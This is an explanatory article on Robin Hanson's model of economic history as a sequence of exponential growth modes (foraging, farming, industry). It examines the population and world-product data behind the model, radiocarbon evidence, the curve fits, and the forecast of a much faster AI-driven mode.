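# Long-run growth as a sequence of exponential modes, and the forecast of an AI growth mode

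## Growth modes and doubling times

The growth-mode model describes human economic history as a short sequence of periods of steady exponential growth, each much faster than the one before. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, developed the model between 1998 and 2000. He estimates that the human economy doubled about every 230,000 years under foraging, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. If growth sped up once more by a similar factor, the economy would double in weeks or months, and Hanson thinks this could happen within about a century.

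Hanson (1998) states in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* that each mode grew over a hundred times faster than the last. The rounded doubling times above fall by a factor of about 250 from 230,000 years to 900, but by a factor of only 60 from 900 years to 15. Hanson's figure of over a hundred depends on a curve he fitted to the data, in which the change to industry is still under way and the doubling time eventually falls to about six years.

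### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when its doubling time stays the same, whatever its size. At low growth rates, the doubling time in years is about 70 divided by the yearly growth rate in per cent. A doubling time of 15 years therefore means growth of about 4.7% a year, 900 years means about 0.08%, and 230,000 years means about 0.0003% (author's calculation).

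Two population estimates are enough to reproduce the foraging figure. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson estimated that there were about 10,000 protohumans two million years ago and about 4 million people when farming began. That 400-fold increase is about 8.6 doublings, or one every 230,000 years or slightly more (author's calculation). This assumes that growth was steady throughout the period, which can't be confirmed from two estimates.

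In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, writes exponential growth as dy/dt = sy and hyperbolic growth as dy/dt = sy^(1+B), with B greater than zero. If B is 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 1,000 years, the second takes 500 and the third 250, and infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years (author's calculation). In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to world population, and it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026.

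The two curves imply different roles for the agricultural and industrial revolutions. When Roodman plots world product on axes where hyperbolic growth is a straight line, the revolutions appear as gentle waves around it. In Hanson's model, they are the only events that changed the growth rate. Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* examines the hyperbolic view as a claim about the whole period from the first farmers to the 20th century, and traces it to a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky raises the possibility of a mixture, with gradual acceleration in some periods and distinct modes in others.

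### World product and population

World product, also called gross world product, is the market value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. Economists have direct estimates of it for only the last century or two. For earlier periods, Hanson relied on a series that the economic historian Brad DeLong built mostly from population estimates.

Population can stand in for output under Malthusian conditions, in which population grows until income per person is back near subsistence. Suppose that a better plough raises the harvest by a tenth. People eat better for a while, so more children survive, and the population grows until the extra food is feeding a tenth more people, each about as poor as before. Output and population have then both risen by a tenth. Hanson therefore measures world product in units of one person living at subsistence income.

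Kates (1997), in *Population, Technology, and the Human Environment*, quotes Thomas Malthus's thought experiment about unchecked growth, in which a population that doubles every 25 years soon fills the earth and then the planets of other stars. Settlers with plenty of new land sometimes multiplied very fast, but farming populations as a whole grew far more slowly over the long run. DeLong, in *Ensorcelled by þe Devil of Malthus*, estimates that they doubled about every 1,500 years between 3000 BC and AD 1500. Hanson's estimate is 900 years, though his farming era covers a longer period.

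Population stopped being a good proxy for output with the rise of industry, when output began to grow faster than population. Income per person has risen about tenfold in the past two centuries (Galor 2010, *Unified Growth Theory and Comparative Development*). Population figures would now miss most of the growth in output, so Hanson models world product and uses population only where no better data exist.

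### What counts as a mode

A growth mode is a long period in which world product grows at a roughly constant exponential rate. Only the rate matters, so an invention can transform daily life without starting a new mode. Hanson (2004), in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, lists many innovations that on his reading did not change the growth rate, including language, fire, writing, cities, sailing, printing presses, steam engines, electricity, assembly lines, and radio. The 2008 article adds computers and plastics. Steady growth consists of inventions like these and would presumably stop without a constant supply of them. Hanson treats even the steam engine, usually the emblem of the industrial revolution, as one of many products of the industrial mode.

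His explanation starts from diminishing returns. A tractor has thousands of parts, so even a large improvement in one of them improves the tractor only slightly. The power of a personal computer for a given price doubled every couple of years, yet someone who used it for word processing noticed little difference from one machine to the next. The world economy has more interacting parts than anything else people have made, so individual breakthroughs should average out more there than anywhere else. Within a mode, growth also slows as innovators use up the easy ideas, but a larger economy can explore more ideas at once, which speeds growth up.

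The evidence for this is good for recent decades and very thin for the distant past. Hanson points to the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates of world product for 1950 to 2003, which show fairly steady growth through enormous technical change, with no visible acceleration from any single technology. The same check is impossible for early technologies such as fire, because Hanson's series contains just two estimates from before 10,000 BC. A technology could have doubled or halved the growth rate for a hundred thousand years without leaving a trace in the series.

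Many things grow faster than the economy as a whole, but nearly all slow down once the size of the economy begins to limit them. Very rarely, Hanson argues, a fast-growing process reorganises the economy so thoroughly that total growth speeds up to match it. Such a process can exist for a long time before it noticeably affects total growth. For example, suppose a farming economy doubles every 900 years and contains a new sector that makes up one thousandth of output and doubles every 15 years. At first the new sector adds about 0.005 percentage points to the yearly growth rate. After 150 years it is nearly as large as the rest of the economy (author's calculation).

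### Why a faster mode did not start earlier

An economy can double every 15 years, but doubling once took 900. Hanson explains the difference by proposing that each mode has a threshold, so a new way of growing may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. In his 2004 essay, he suggests that growth through culture might have required large enough animal brains, farming a dense enough population of hunters, and industry enough farmers.

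In one variant of the idea, people discover a new mode by chance as they try things, and a larger economy makes more attempts, so discovery becomes more likely. This variant also implies that a transition comes around the time the economy reaches a particular size, though the exact date depends partly on luck.

The simplest version of the model has no such threshold, so one has to be added. That version sums several exponential curves that all run through the entire period. Roodman points out that this implies the growth processes behind farming and industry were already present among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, at levels too small to measure. Taken literally, this soon gives implausible results. If the industrial part of the economy was worth ten billion subsistence incomes in 1900, and it halved every 15 years going back in time, then by about 1400 it was worth less than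 the output of one person (author's calculation). Either industrial growth began at some point or its early growth followed a different course. The curve describes the totals but doesn't explain where the new process came from.

Hanson offers only a tentative guess about what the new process was. He looked for things that were already growing at the industrial rate while the rest of the economy was still slow, and found a candidate in figures that the historian of science Derek de Solla Price collected. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world product still took about a century to double. Other measures of science grew at somewhat different rates, with "important" discoveries doubling every 20 years and the number of American engineers every 10. Hanson suggests that under farming, knowledge spread from place to place in seeds and artefacts,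 and that the industrial mode began when networks of specialists started to pass it on by subject. He says the match in timing supports this only weakly. It is one coincidence, and the doubling time varies by a factor of two depending on which scientific activity one counts.

The threshold account also has trouble explaining why some large, advanced societies did not industrialise first, the standard example being China. Kates describes a model by the demographer Ronald Lee that tries to address this. In it, technology determines how many people the land can feed, crowding pushes people towards better technology, and a society can have too many people as well as too few. Lee speculated that Africa had too few people to force more intensive farming, while China had so many that little surplus remained to invest in the technology that mattered. If he is right, scale is at most a necessary condition.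 Kates concludes that intense study has produced no agreed explanation of the great technological revolutions, and Hanson concedes that economists do not know precisely how or why the industrial one happened. The thresholds are therefore reasonable guesses made after the fact, and nobody has measured one independently of the transition it is supposed to explain.

### History of the idea

Historians described long-run growth in stages long before anyone fitted a curve to it. Hanson cites the economic historian Carlo Cipolla, whose history of world population, in print in the 1960s, describes slow growth among hunter-gatherers, faster growth with domesticated plants and animals, and still faster growth with science and industry. The ecologist Edward Deevey graphed the stages in "The Human Population" (Scientific American, September 1960). He plotted population against years before the present,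 both on logarithmic scales, and the graph showed three surges that he linked to toolmaking, agriculture and the scientific-industrial revolution.

Kates, who later updated the graph, read each surge as a burst of exponential growth followed by approximate stability. Hanson remarked that the curves could just as well be simple exponentials. On Deevey's time axis, the stretch from 10,000 to 1,000 years ago is as wide as the stretch from 1,000 to 100 years ago. A population that doubles every 900 years doubles ten times in the earlier stretch and once in the later one, so steady growth looks like a surge that levels off (author's calculation).

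Others came close to the model in the 1990s. In 1994, Jesse Ausubel and Perrin Meyer speculated about a fourth surge, driven by information, but did not develop the idea. In 1995, Joel Cohen considered a sum of exponentials for world population but rejected it. According to Hanson, Cohen did not test it formally.

Hanson first announced his own version on 5 June 1998, in a short message to a mailing list. The message, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), said that the economy might move within about 50 years to a mode with a doubling time between one month and four years. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998), from the same month, uses "mode" in another sense. It distinguishes a slow mode, where people's impatience to consume limits investment, from a fast one, where the world's wealth is the limit. It also doubts that any single new technology could quickly push the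 economy into very fast growth. When Hal Finney forwarded Hanson's 2004 essay to another mailing list, he asked how Hanson could reconcile it with that earlier paper. The essay gives at least part of an answer, since it relies on machines able to do almost everything that people do, a far larger change than the spread of computers.

The full paper dates from 11 September 1998, and Hanson revised it repeatedly during 2000. In March 2000 he told a mailing list, in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (Hanson 2000), that he now basically predicted a "singularity", with a doubling time in weeks. Roodman surveyed work on very long-run growth two decades later and found nothing else like the paper. According to a plain-language account from Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where Roodman worked, Hanson was the first to study economic output over such a long period, whereas earlier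 writers had studied population.

The 2008 article presented the argument to engineers. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) starts from the next growth mode and describes a society of brain emulations, which are computer models of particular scanned human brains. In a talk about the book, Hanson said the straightforward projection was a transition of perhaps ten years or less, after which the economy would double roughly every month.

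Other writers use the same three ages but do not assume a regular speed-up from one to the next. Freethink's *AI can dramatically expand human agency* puts yearly growth at under 0.01% in the stone age, below 1% under agriculture and a few per cent under industry. From this it projects a fourth age of sustained double-digit growth, in which the world economy would double in years rather than the weeks or months Hanson expects.

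## How two million years of world product were estimated

Systematic estimates of national income began no earlier than the 17th century, according to Asterisk's *GDP*, so every figure for an earlier date is a reconstruction. Hanson's series has 54 estimates of world product, from two million BC to the present. Nearly all come from DeLong, who multiplied population by income per person, and Hanson changed only the oldest.

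### Population and income since 10,000 BC

In *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present* (1998), DeLong started from Maddison's estimates of income per person for 1820 to 1992, which are in 1990 international dollars, a unit that adjusts for price differences between countries. For population, DeLong used a series that Kremer published in 1993. Kremer relied on Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) for dates from 10,000 BC to 1900, and on Deevey for earlier dates. In this series, world population was 4 million in 10,000 BC, 50 million in 1000 BC, 170 million in AD 1, 425 million in 1500 and 900 million in 1800.

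Income per person before 1820 still had to be estimated. DeLong noticed that from the early 19th century until about the Second World War, world population grew faster when average income was higher. Each extra percentage point of yearly population growth went with another $1,165 of income per person, and a straight line fitted the data closely (adjusted R² of 0.84). He interpreted this as a Malthusian relation. If he was right, an ancient population's income can be estimated from its growth rate.

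The estimate for 1500 shows how this works. In Kremer's series, population grew by 0.19% a year over the century before 1500, by 0.25% a year over the century after, and not at all between 1600 and 1650. These rates average about 0.15%, which at $1,165 per percentage point comes to $172 per person. Adding the roughly $340 that the line gives for zero population growth makes $512, the figure in DeLong's table (author's calculation). Multiplying by 425 million people gives a world product of about $218 billion.

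Roodman objects that DeLong took a relation from the period when the world was escaping Malthusian conditions and applied it to the period when those conditions still held. He also worked out that DeLong had averaged growth over three intervals without allowing for their very different lengths, and had fitted the line partly to interpolated values. The method's results matched poorly with estimates that Maddison published later, in which income falls slightly between AD 1 and 1000, from $467 to $453, rather than rising from $404 to $494 as DeLong's method has it.

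For the farming era, though, these errors have little effect on the growth rate. DeLong also published a version in which income per person stays constant before 1500. Between 10,000 BC and 1500, world product doubles about every 1,570 years in his preferred version and about every 1,710 years in the constant-income one (author's calculation). The two figures are close because income per person fluctuated within a narrow band while population grew a hundredfold. Hanson (2000) therefore presents DeLong's relation as a way to fill the gap between about 1500, when income per person began to rise, and about 1850.

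An adjustment for new goods has more effect on the industrial era. Maddison's method values past output at recent prices and does not account for goods that people in 1800 could not buy. DeLong estimated that about three-quarters of world spending in the 1990s went on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800. He therefore added a further fourfold rise in output per person since that date, and called the choice somewhat arbitrary. Hanson used the series that includes this adjustment, in which world product doubles every 15 years between 1950 and 2000. Without the adjustment, it doubles about every 18 years, and the average doubling time from 1800 to 2000 rises from 25 to 34 years (author's calculation). Roodman leaves the adjustment out because products also improved and multiplied between 800 and 1800, and he had no way to measure by how much.

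### How reliable the figures are

Published estimates of past world population agree well. DeLong found only one large exception, an estimate for 5000 BC about eight times higher than the rest, but he warned that agreement did not make the figures correct. Roodman explains that the estimates are not independent, because authors copied or adjusted earlier figures and extended them further back in time. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), Maddison drew heavily on McEvedy and Jones for all his population figures before 1500, so his work is not an independent check either.

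Garfinkel thinks the data before 1500 are too poor to show how growth behaved. Even for 1500 to 1800, he considers the population figures for most of the world to be guesses, and he notes that estimates of China's population made as late as the 1970s differed by up to 15%. When he fitted a curve to population up to 1700, he could not distinguish steady exponential growth from mild acceleration, but he gave this result little weight because the data were poor. His criticism applies to both Hanson's modes and the hyperbolic curve, since they depend on the same population figures.

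*Historical economic growth trends*, by the research group AI Impacts, is more favourable, calling DeLong's estimates plausible, though the group had not analysed them in depth. It finds that its conclusions do not seem sensitive to the population figures before 10,000 BC, which Hanson had criticised. But AI Impacts was asking whether growth rates have risen greatly over history, which they clearly have. Hanson's first speed-up factor, the ratio between the foraging and farming doubling times, depends directly on those early figures.

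Later work has revised parts of the record. When DeLong reprinted his paper in Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014), he wrote that it was due for an update because his thinking had changed on several issues. In a passage reproduced in Equitable Growth's *The Challenges of Updating the Contours of the World Economy*, the economic historian Emanuele Felice puts European income in 1500 at more than $1,000 per person, compared with Maddison's $771. That would make Europe's growth faster before 1500 and slower in the three centuries after it. The long-run series in Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* (2025) combines Maddison's work with World Bank data, but it goes back only to AD 1, so it can't be used to check estimates for the foraging era.

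### The foraging era

Hanson dismissed Deevey's three estimates for dates before 10,000 BC as forty-year-old speculations and replaced them with two newer ones. He took his figure of 10,000 people in two million BC from a review of genetic evidence by John Hawks and colleagues (2000). For 750,000 BC he used half a million people, Kenneth Weiss's 1984 estimate for the period from one million to 500,000 BC.

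With these two points, growth under foraging looks steady. Population rises from 10,000 to half a million in 1.25 million years, doubling every 220,000 years, and then to 4 million in another 740,000 years, doubling every 250,000 (author's calculation). Weiss's estimate is the only point between the two ends, so it is the only check on whether growth was steady. It appears to contain a mistake. Roodman found that Weiss assumed an inhabited area of 34.5 million square kilometres and 0.28 people per square kilometre, which gives 9.65 million people, almost twenty times the half million in the paper. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss quickly assumed there was an error. The error could be in the density rather than the total, so the figure he meant to give is uncertain.

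For the earliest populations, Roodman kept Deevey's older numbers, which are 125,000 people in one million BC, 1 million in 300,000 BC and 3.34 million in 25,000 BC. He saw no clear improvement in the genetic estimates. Geneticists can estimate the size of an ancient population from the variation in people's DNA today, because a small group of ancestors passes on little variation. But this method counts only people who bred and whose descendants survive, so many more people may have been alive. Deevey's numbers are rough too. He got the figure for 300,000 BC by assuming 0.012 people per square kilometre over 85 million square kilometres.

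The choice of starting point makes little difference to average growth. The table shows the growth needed to reach 4 million people in 10,000 BC from several starting points (author's calculations).

| Starting population | Doublings | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 in two million BC (Hanson's figure) | 8.6 | 230,000 years |
| 20,000 in two million BC (the genetic estimate as Roodman reports it) | 7.6 | 260,000 years |
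| 100,000 in two million BC (hypothetical, if most groups died out) | 5.3 | 370,000 years |
| 125,000 in one million BC (Deevey's figure) | 5.0 | 200,000 years |

Even a tenfold error in the starting population adds or removes only about three doublings, spread over a million years or more, so the average growth rate is fairly reliable if the dates are right. In Deevey's figures, though, growth speeds up over time. The population doubles every 230,000 years up to 300,000 BC, every 160,000 years from then until 25,000 BC, and every 58,000 years after that (author's calculation).

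Genetic evidence does little to support steady population growth. Hawks and colleagues reported that they could not reject exponential growth between two million BC and 10,000 BC, but their data may also be compatible with many other paths. Studies of mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit from their mothers, suggest that anatomically modern humans spent their first 100,000 years in small, isolated groups in Africa, close to extinction. If the population was still only 10,000 as late as 100,000 years ago and then grew steadily to 4 million by 10,000 BC, it would have doubled every 10,000 years during that growth, although the average since two million BC would still be one doubling every 230,000 years (author's calculation).

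### Foragers and early farmers in the radiocarbon record

Archaeologists can estimate growth rates from radiocarbon dates, without using the population series. Larger populations leave behind more charcoal, bone and other material that can be dated this way. Each date has a margin of error, so researchers treat it as a spread of probability over several possible years and add up the spreads for a region. They then correct the total because less of the older material survives. The height of the resulting curve indicates relative population, and its slope gives the growth rate.

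In *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2016) applied the method to 7,900 dates from Wyoming and Colorado, where people lived by foraging. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, the population grew by about 0.041% ± 0.003% a year, doubling every 1,700 years. Published radiocarbon studies gave similar rates for Australia, for North America as a whole, and for Europe, where people were farming or starting to farm. Zahid and colleagues concluded that agriculture had not raised the long-run growth rate, and that something common to the species or the whole planet, such as biology or climate, had set it.

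In *Prehistoric hunter–gatherer population growth rates rival those of agriculturalists*, a commentary published with the paper, Bettinger (2016) accepted the comparison and called the result compelling. Another radiocarbon study, *Amplitude of travelling front as inferred from 14C*, covers Europe and the Near East. After correcting for lost material, it finds steady exponential growth of 0.034% a year, with no lasting break from that trend before farming. It finds a rise above the trend beginning about 7,800 years ago, when farming was spreading through Europe.

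Other evidence shows larger effects from farming. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* uses the proportion of young people among buried skeletons, which is higher in a growing population because more children are born. The proportion shows no growth among the last European foragers. It rises for about 720 years after farming first appears in a region and then stays roughly level for almost a thousand. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (2023) reports that the population of the central Mediterranean increased markedly from the arrival of farming about 8,100 years ago to a peak 600 years later.

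These findings fit together if farming raised the number of people the land could feed, and the population then grew to that limit and stopped. A region would see several centuries of rapid growth, but its growth rate over many thousands of years would change much less. In some regions the population later fell. It was unclear whether such declines were typical of early farming or had local causes, so Roe and Hinz (2024) set out in *Estimating the prevalance of post-agricultural population declines through the global radiocarbon record* to estimate how common they were worldwide.

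The population series doesn't show a steady farming mode either. In Kremer's figures, world population takes 5,000 years after 10,000 BC to rise from 4 million to 5 million, a doubling time of 15,500 years. It then doubles every 1,200 years until 1000 BC, every 570 years until AD 1, every 1,560 years until 1000 and every 730 years until 1500. Over the whole period from 10,000 BC to AD 1, it doubles about every 1,850 years, close to the radiocarbon rate (author's calculation). Hanson's figure of 900 years fits the period after about 5000 BC, when the farming term dominates his curve.

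### What this means for the first speed-up

In Hanson's model, the economy grew about 250 times faster under farming than under foraging. If foragers could double their numbers every 1,700 years for seven thousand years, and farmers doubled theirs every 900 years, growth under farming was about twice as fast. If both grew at the rate estimated from radiocarbon dates, they grew at the same speed.

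A defender of the model can answer that a growth rate over a few thousand years need not match the average over two million. The foragers of Wyoming and Colorado lived at an unusual time, as the last ice age gave way to a warmer and more stable climate. Their growth rate can't have held for long before that. Zahid and colleagues calculate that if the world's population had always grown at 0.04% a year until it reached a billion in 1800, only a few people would have been alive 50,000 years ago. Over most of the foraging era, growth must have been far slower on average, or crashes must have wiped out most of the gains.

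Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020), in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, give reasons to expect population crashes. Census data for recent foragers show much faster growth than the radiocarbon record, such as 1.6% a year among the Hadza of Tanzania and 2% among the Aché of Paraguay. At rates of 1 to 3%, a hundred people would become billions in under 2,000 years. Tax records from the 16th to the 18th century show Sámi communities in northern Norway and Finland growing at similar rates and then shrinking. In one part of Finland, the population grew rapidly just before it collapsed between 1645 and 1655, when the Sámi complained of hunger and scarce game.

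To test whether radiocarbon dates would reveal such swings, Tallavaara and Jørgensen simulated a forager population that rose and fell every 50 to 100 years, drew 5,000 dates from it and rebuilt the population curve from those dates. The rebuilt curve showed only the long-term average population, which followed the amount of food the environment produced, and not the swings. They conclude that forager populations can't keep growing for long unless their environment becomes more productive. If they are right, the growth rate in Wyoming and Colorado reflects an improving environment, and growth at that rate would have ended when the environment stopped improving.

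The demographic arithmetic also suggests that an outside limit kept forager numbers down. Using death rates from modern foragers, Zahid and colleagues estimate that growth of 0.04% a year requires 4.11 births per woman. With 4.15 births, the growth rate would double. Births and deaths are unlikely to have stayed so closely balanced for thousands of years by chance, but a limit on food would keep bringing the population back towards the same level.

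This answer leaves the two-million-year average intact but weakens the case for a foraging mode. Hanson's model requires a process that grew steadily at a slow rate until a faster one overtook it. If climate and food supply determined the number of foragers, the 230,000-year doubling time is only an average between two estimates far apart in time, and perhaps no population ever grew at that rate for long. Tallavaara and Jørgensen add that the prehistoric parts of global population curves are usually assumptions, so their smoothness is not evidence that growth was smooth.

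Hanson also averages foraging growth over almost two million years, including every ice age and crash, but farming growth over only about seven thousand years of fairly stable climate. Over similar lengths of time in the same climate, the two rates differ by a factor of about 2 at most. If forager numbers began to rise only 100,000 years ago, as in the example above, the factor is about 11. It reaches 250 only if foraging growth is averaged over the full two million years.

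## Fitting the record with three or four exponentials

Hanson fitted two formulas to his 54 estimates of world product. One adds up four exponential curves. The other joins three curves with a CES (constant elasticity of substitution) combination, which lets the change from one mode to the next be sharp or gradual. He chose the parameters by least squares on logarithms, looking for the curve with the smallest sum of squared differences between its logarithm and the logarithms of the estimates. World product grew about 50-million-fold over the period (author's calculation), so without logarithms the fit would have depended almost entirely on the last few decades.

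The figures below come from the May 2000 revision of Hanson's paper. He reports the same two fits in the abstract of the December 2000 version.

### A sum of four exponentials

The simpler formula treats world product as the sum of four exponential curves, each with its own starting level and doubling time. At first, the slowest curve makes up nearly all of the total. A faster curve starts far smaller but eventually overtakes it, and then largely determines the total's growth rate.

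| Mode | Doubling time | Becomes the largest term | Speed-up factor | Doublings of world product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | start of the data, 2,000,000 BC | – | 8.7 |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 270 | 7.5 |
| (no name) | 58 years | 1730 | 15 | 3.2 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 3.9 | over 6.3 |

The speed-up factors follow from the doubling times. The last column gives Hanson's estimate of how much each mode added to world product. His own table also includes the growth of animal brains as a possible mode before hunting.

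Hanson reports an average error of 1.8% and attributes most of it to fluctuations lasting roughly 500 to 1,500 years, which the formula leaves out. He doesn't say what the 1.8% is a percentage of, but it is probably the logarithm of world product rather than world product itself, because the errors in the latter are much larger. Between 1000 BC and AD 1, population grew 3.4-fold in the series he used, while a curve that doubles every 860 years grows only 2.2-fold, so a curve that matched the figure for 1000 BC would be about a third too low by AD 1. If the 1.8% refers to logarithms, it amounts to a factor of about 1.4 in world product at that date (author's calculation). The formula therefore fits closely over 25 doublings but only loosely in any particular century.

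Three of the four terms correspond to a familiar era. The 58-year term, which is the largest from 1730 to 1903, does not, and Hanson found it hard to interpret. He concluded that it compensates for a limitation of the formula. When two exponentials are added, their growth rates alone determine how long the changeover takes. A direct change from a doubling time of 860 years to one of 15 would be mostly complete within about a century (author's calculation), but world product sped up more gradually. The extra term provides an intermediate step. Hanson found that the sum fits visibly much worse with only three terms.

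If the 58-year term were a real mode, the pattern in the speed-ups would disappear. Farming would have been 270 times faster than hunting, but the next two modes would have been only 15 and 4 times faster than the modes before them. Hanson's claim that each mode grew over a hundred times faster than the last depends on treating those two steps as one slow transition.

### The CES combination

To allow for a slow transition, Hanson replaced the plus sign with a formula that economists use to combine inputs to production:

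C(x, y, a) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old mode, y is the new one, and a is the CES power. When a is 1, the formula adds x and y. As a becomes very large, the result approaches the larger of x and y, so growth switches abruptly when the new mode overtakes the old. As a goes to minus infinity, the result approaches the smaller of the two, so the slower mode permanently limits the total.

Powers between 0 and 1 make the transition more gradual than addition does. As the power a shrinks towards 0, the growth rate of the total gets closer to the average of the two rates and stays there for longer (author's calculation). Hanson instead gives the result at a = 0, where the formula is undefined, as the product xy, whose growth rate is the sum of the two. He is right, though, that the transition becomes infinitely slow as a approaches 0.

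Three modes require two combinations, one inside the other. Farming joins hunting with one power, and industry then joins the result with another.

| Mode | Doubling time | Becomes the largest term | Speed-up factor | Doublings of world product | CES power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | start of the data, 2,000,000 BC | – | 8.9 | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 250 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
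| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 140 | over 9.2 | 0.094 |

The average error is 1.7%. Both versions have eight free parameters. The sum has four levels and four growth rates, while the CES version has three levels, three growth rates and two powers. Hanson prefers the CES version.

He interprets a power above 1 as substitution, meaning that the two modes compete, and a power below 1 as complementarity, meaning that each makes the other more productive. When x and y are equal, ordinary addition gives a total that is twice either one. Farming's power of 2.4 gives a total only 1.33 times either one, while industry's power of 0.094 gives a total about 1,600 times either one (author's calculations).

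Hanson finds both results plausible. Hunters and farmers competed for the same land and labour. Industry and farming helped each other, because better farming freed workers for industry and farms adopted industrial technology. The farming power is unusual because it exceeds 1, the value at which two inputs are perfect substitutes and the maximum allowed in textbook production theory.

### How long a transition takes

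The CES formula also determines the length of a transition. Suppose the old mode x grows at rate g and the new mode y at a faster rate h. Differentiating the logarithm of C gives the growth rate of the total:

growth rate of C = (1 − w)g + wh, where w = y^a / (x^a + y^a)

Total growth is a weighted average of the two rates, with weight w on the new mode. The ratio w/(1 − w) equals (y/x)^a. Since y/x grows at the rate h − g, the logarithm of w/(1 − w) rises linearly over time with slope a(h − g). So w follows an S-shaped logistic curve that rises slowly from 0, fastest at one half, and slowly again towards 1.

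For the weight to go from 10% to 90%, w/(1 − w) has to rise from 1/9 to 9, which is a factor of 81. The natural logarithm of 81 is about 4.39, so the time required is

4.39 / (a(h − g))

Farming's doubling time of 909 years means growth of about 0.076% a year, and hunting's growth is small enough to ignore. Multiplying 0.00076 by the power, 2.4, gives a slope of 0.0018 a year, so the transition to farming takes about 2,400 years, from around 6050 BC to 3650 BC. The continuously compounded growth rates of farming and industry differ by 10.9 percentage points a year. Multiplying 0.109 by the power, 0.094, gives a slope of 0.0103 a year, so the transition to industry takes about 430 years, from around 1806 to 2234 (author's calculations).

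The transition to farming took more years than the transition to industry, but it lasted less than three of farming's doubling times, whereas the transition to industry lasts about 68 of industry's. Hanson calls transitions "sharp" or "gradual" according to their length in doubling times. If the exponentials are simply added, a transition to a much faster mode always takes a little over six of the new mode's doubling times (author's calculations).

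### Why industry overtakes only in 2020

The late date at which industry becomes the largest term puzzled the model's first readers. Hal Finney (2000) read a draft that gave the date as 2019. In *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, posted to the mailing list where Hanson had announced the paper, he asked whether agriculture really still produced more than industry. He also doubted that industry could keep doubling every 6.3 years, since the American stock market had taken about 15 to 20 years to double for most of the century.

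Hanson (2000) replied that halfway through a transition the growth rate is only about half its final value, so a doubling time of 15 years over the previous half-century was consistent with a final doubling time of 6.3 years. The formula implies an average doubling time of about 16 years between 1950 and 2000 (author's calculation), close to the 15 years in the data.

Finney's question about agriculture is harder to answer. In the May revision, Hanson accepts that the modes can't simply be farming and industry, because much of the economy outside farming would then belong to the old mode. The formula also gives odder results. In 1900 the industry term was about two millionths the size of the old one, yet world product was 15 times what the old mode would have produced alone. By 2000 world product was more than 500 times what the old mode would have produced, which agrees with the 9.2 doublings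 in Hanson's table (author's calculations).

No sector of an economy behaves like this. When the power is close to zero, the two terms are more like ingredients, such as land and knowledge, and a tiny amount of one can greatly increase the value of the other. In Hanson's general account of growth modes, a fast-growing sector inside a slow-growing economy eventually becomes most of that economy. That description fits the sum of exponentials, but not the industrial transition in the version he prefers.

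### Hyperbolic fits to the same record

For comparison, Hanson fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. Its average error was 10%, and it reached infinity in 2004. The curve fits poorly because it grows too fast at the end of the series. On a hyperbola whose growth rate is proportional to output, the growth rate is 1 divided by the number of years left before infinity. Such a curve would have world product growing by 25% a year in 2000, four years before infinity, but actual growth was less than 5% (author's calculation).

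A hyperbola fits worse partly because it has only two or three parameters, but this explains little of the gap. The Akaike criterion, a standard way to penalise extra parameters, would deduct 10 to 12 points from the sum of exponentials for its five or six additional ones. The fall in average error from 10% to 1.8% adds roughly 185 points if the 54 errors are independent (author's calculation). The sum of exponentials still scores better even if the errors are far from independent.

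The period covered makes more difference. Johansen and Sornette (2000), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, also used DeLong's figures, but their curves for population and economic output reach infinity much later, in 2052, give or take 10 years. Roodman fitted a randomised hyperbolic model to several versions of the record. When he began at one million BC, the model gave a 98% chance that world product would never take off. Starting at 10,000 BC made takeoff almost certain, and the actual record stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories.

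A single hyperbola therefore fits poorly to a million years of very slow growth followed by a few thousand years of rapid growth, but it fits the period since farming began much better. Hanson's 10% error counts against the hyperbola over the full two million years, but it isn't evidence that growth between 5000 BC and 1700 was exponential.

### Roodman's objections and his own model

Least squares finds the best-fitting version of any formula, even a wrong one. To judge whether the formula is right, a researcher also needs to specify how the data should scatter around it, for example that errors at different dates are independent and have the same variance. Hanson doesn't specify this. In his review of earlier work on very long-run growth, Roodman credits only Kremer's 1993 paper with applying a model to the data by econometric methods. The long fluctuations that Hanson noticed suggest that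 his errors aren't independent. If world product stays above the curve for several centuries, consecutive estimates have similar errors, so his 54 estimates contain less information than 54 independent ones would.

Roodman also objects that the sum has every later mode already growing two million years ago. This applies to farming as well as industry. Before about 23,000 BC, the farming term is less than one person's output (author's calculation). Roodman notes that the sum could be derived from a system of linear differential equations, in which each process grows in proportion to its own size or to that of others. Hanson doesn't use this derivation, and it wouldn't solve the problem, because the fast processes would still have been present from the beginning.

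Hanson can reply that each mode has a threshold, so the formula applies only once a mode is under way. This works well for the plain sum, because if the industry term had begun only in 1700, world product just before that date would have been less than a tenth of a per cent lower. It doesn't work well for the CES version, in which the industry term already makes world product about 48% larger in 1700 than farming alone would, so a start in that year would have produced a sudden jump (author's calculations). The slow transition in the CES version requires the new mode to have been at work long before anyone could have observed it.

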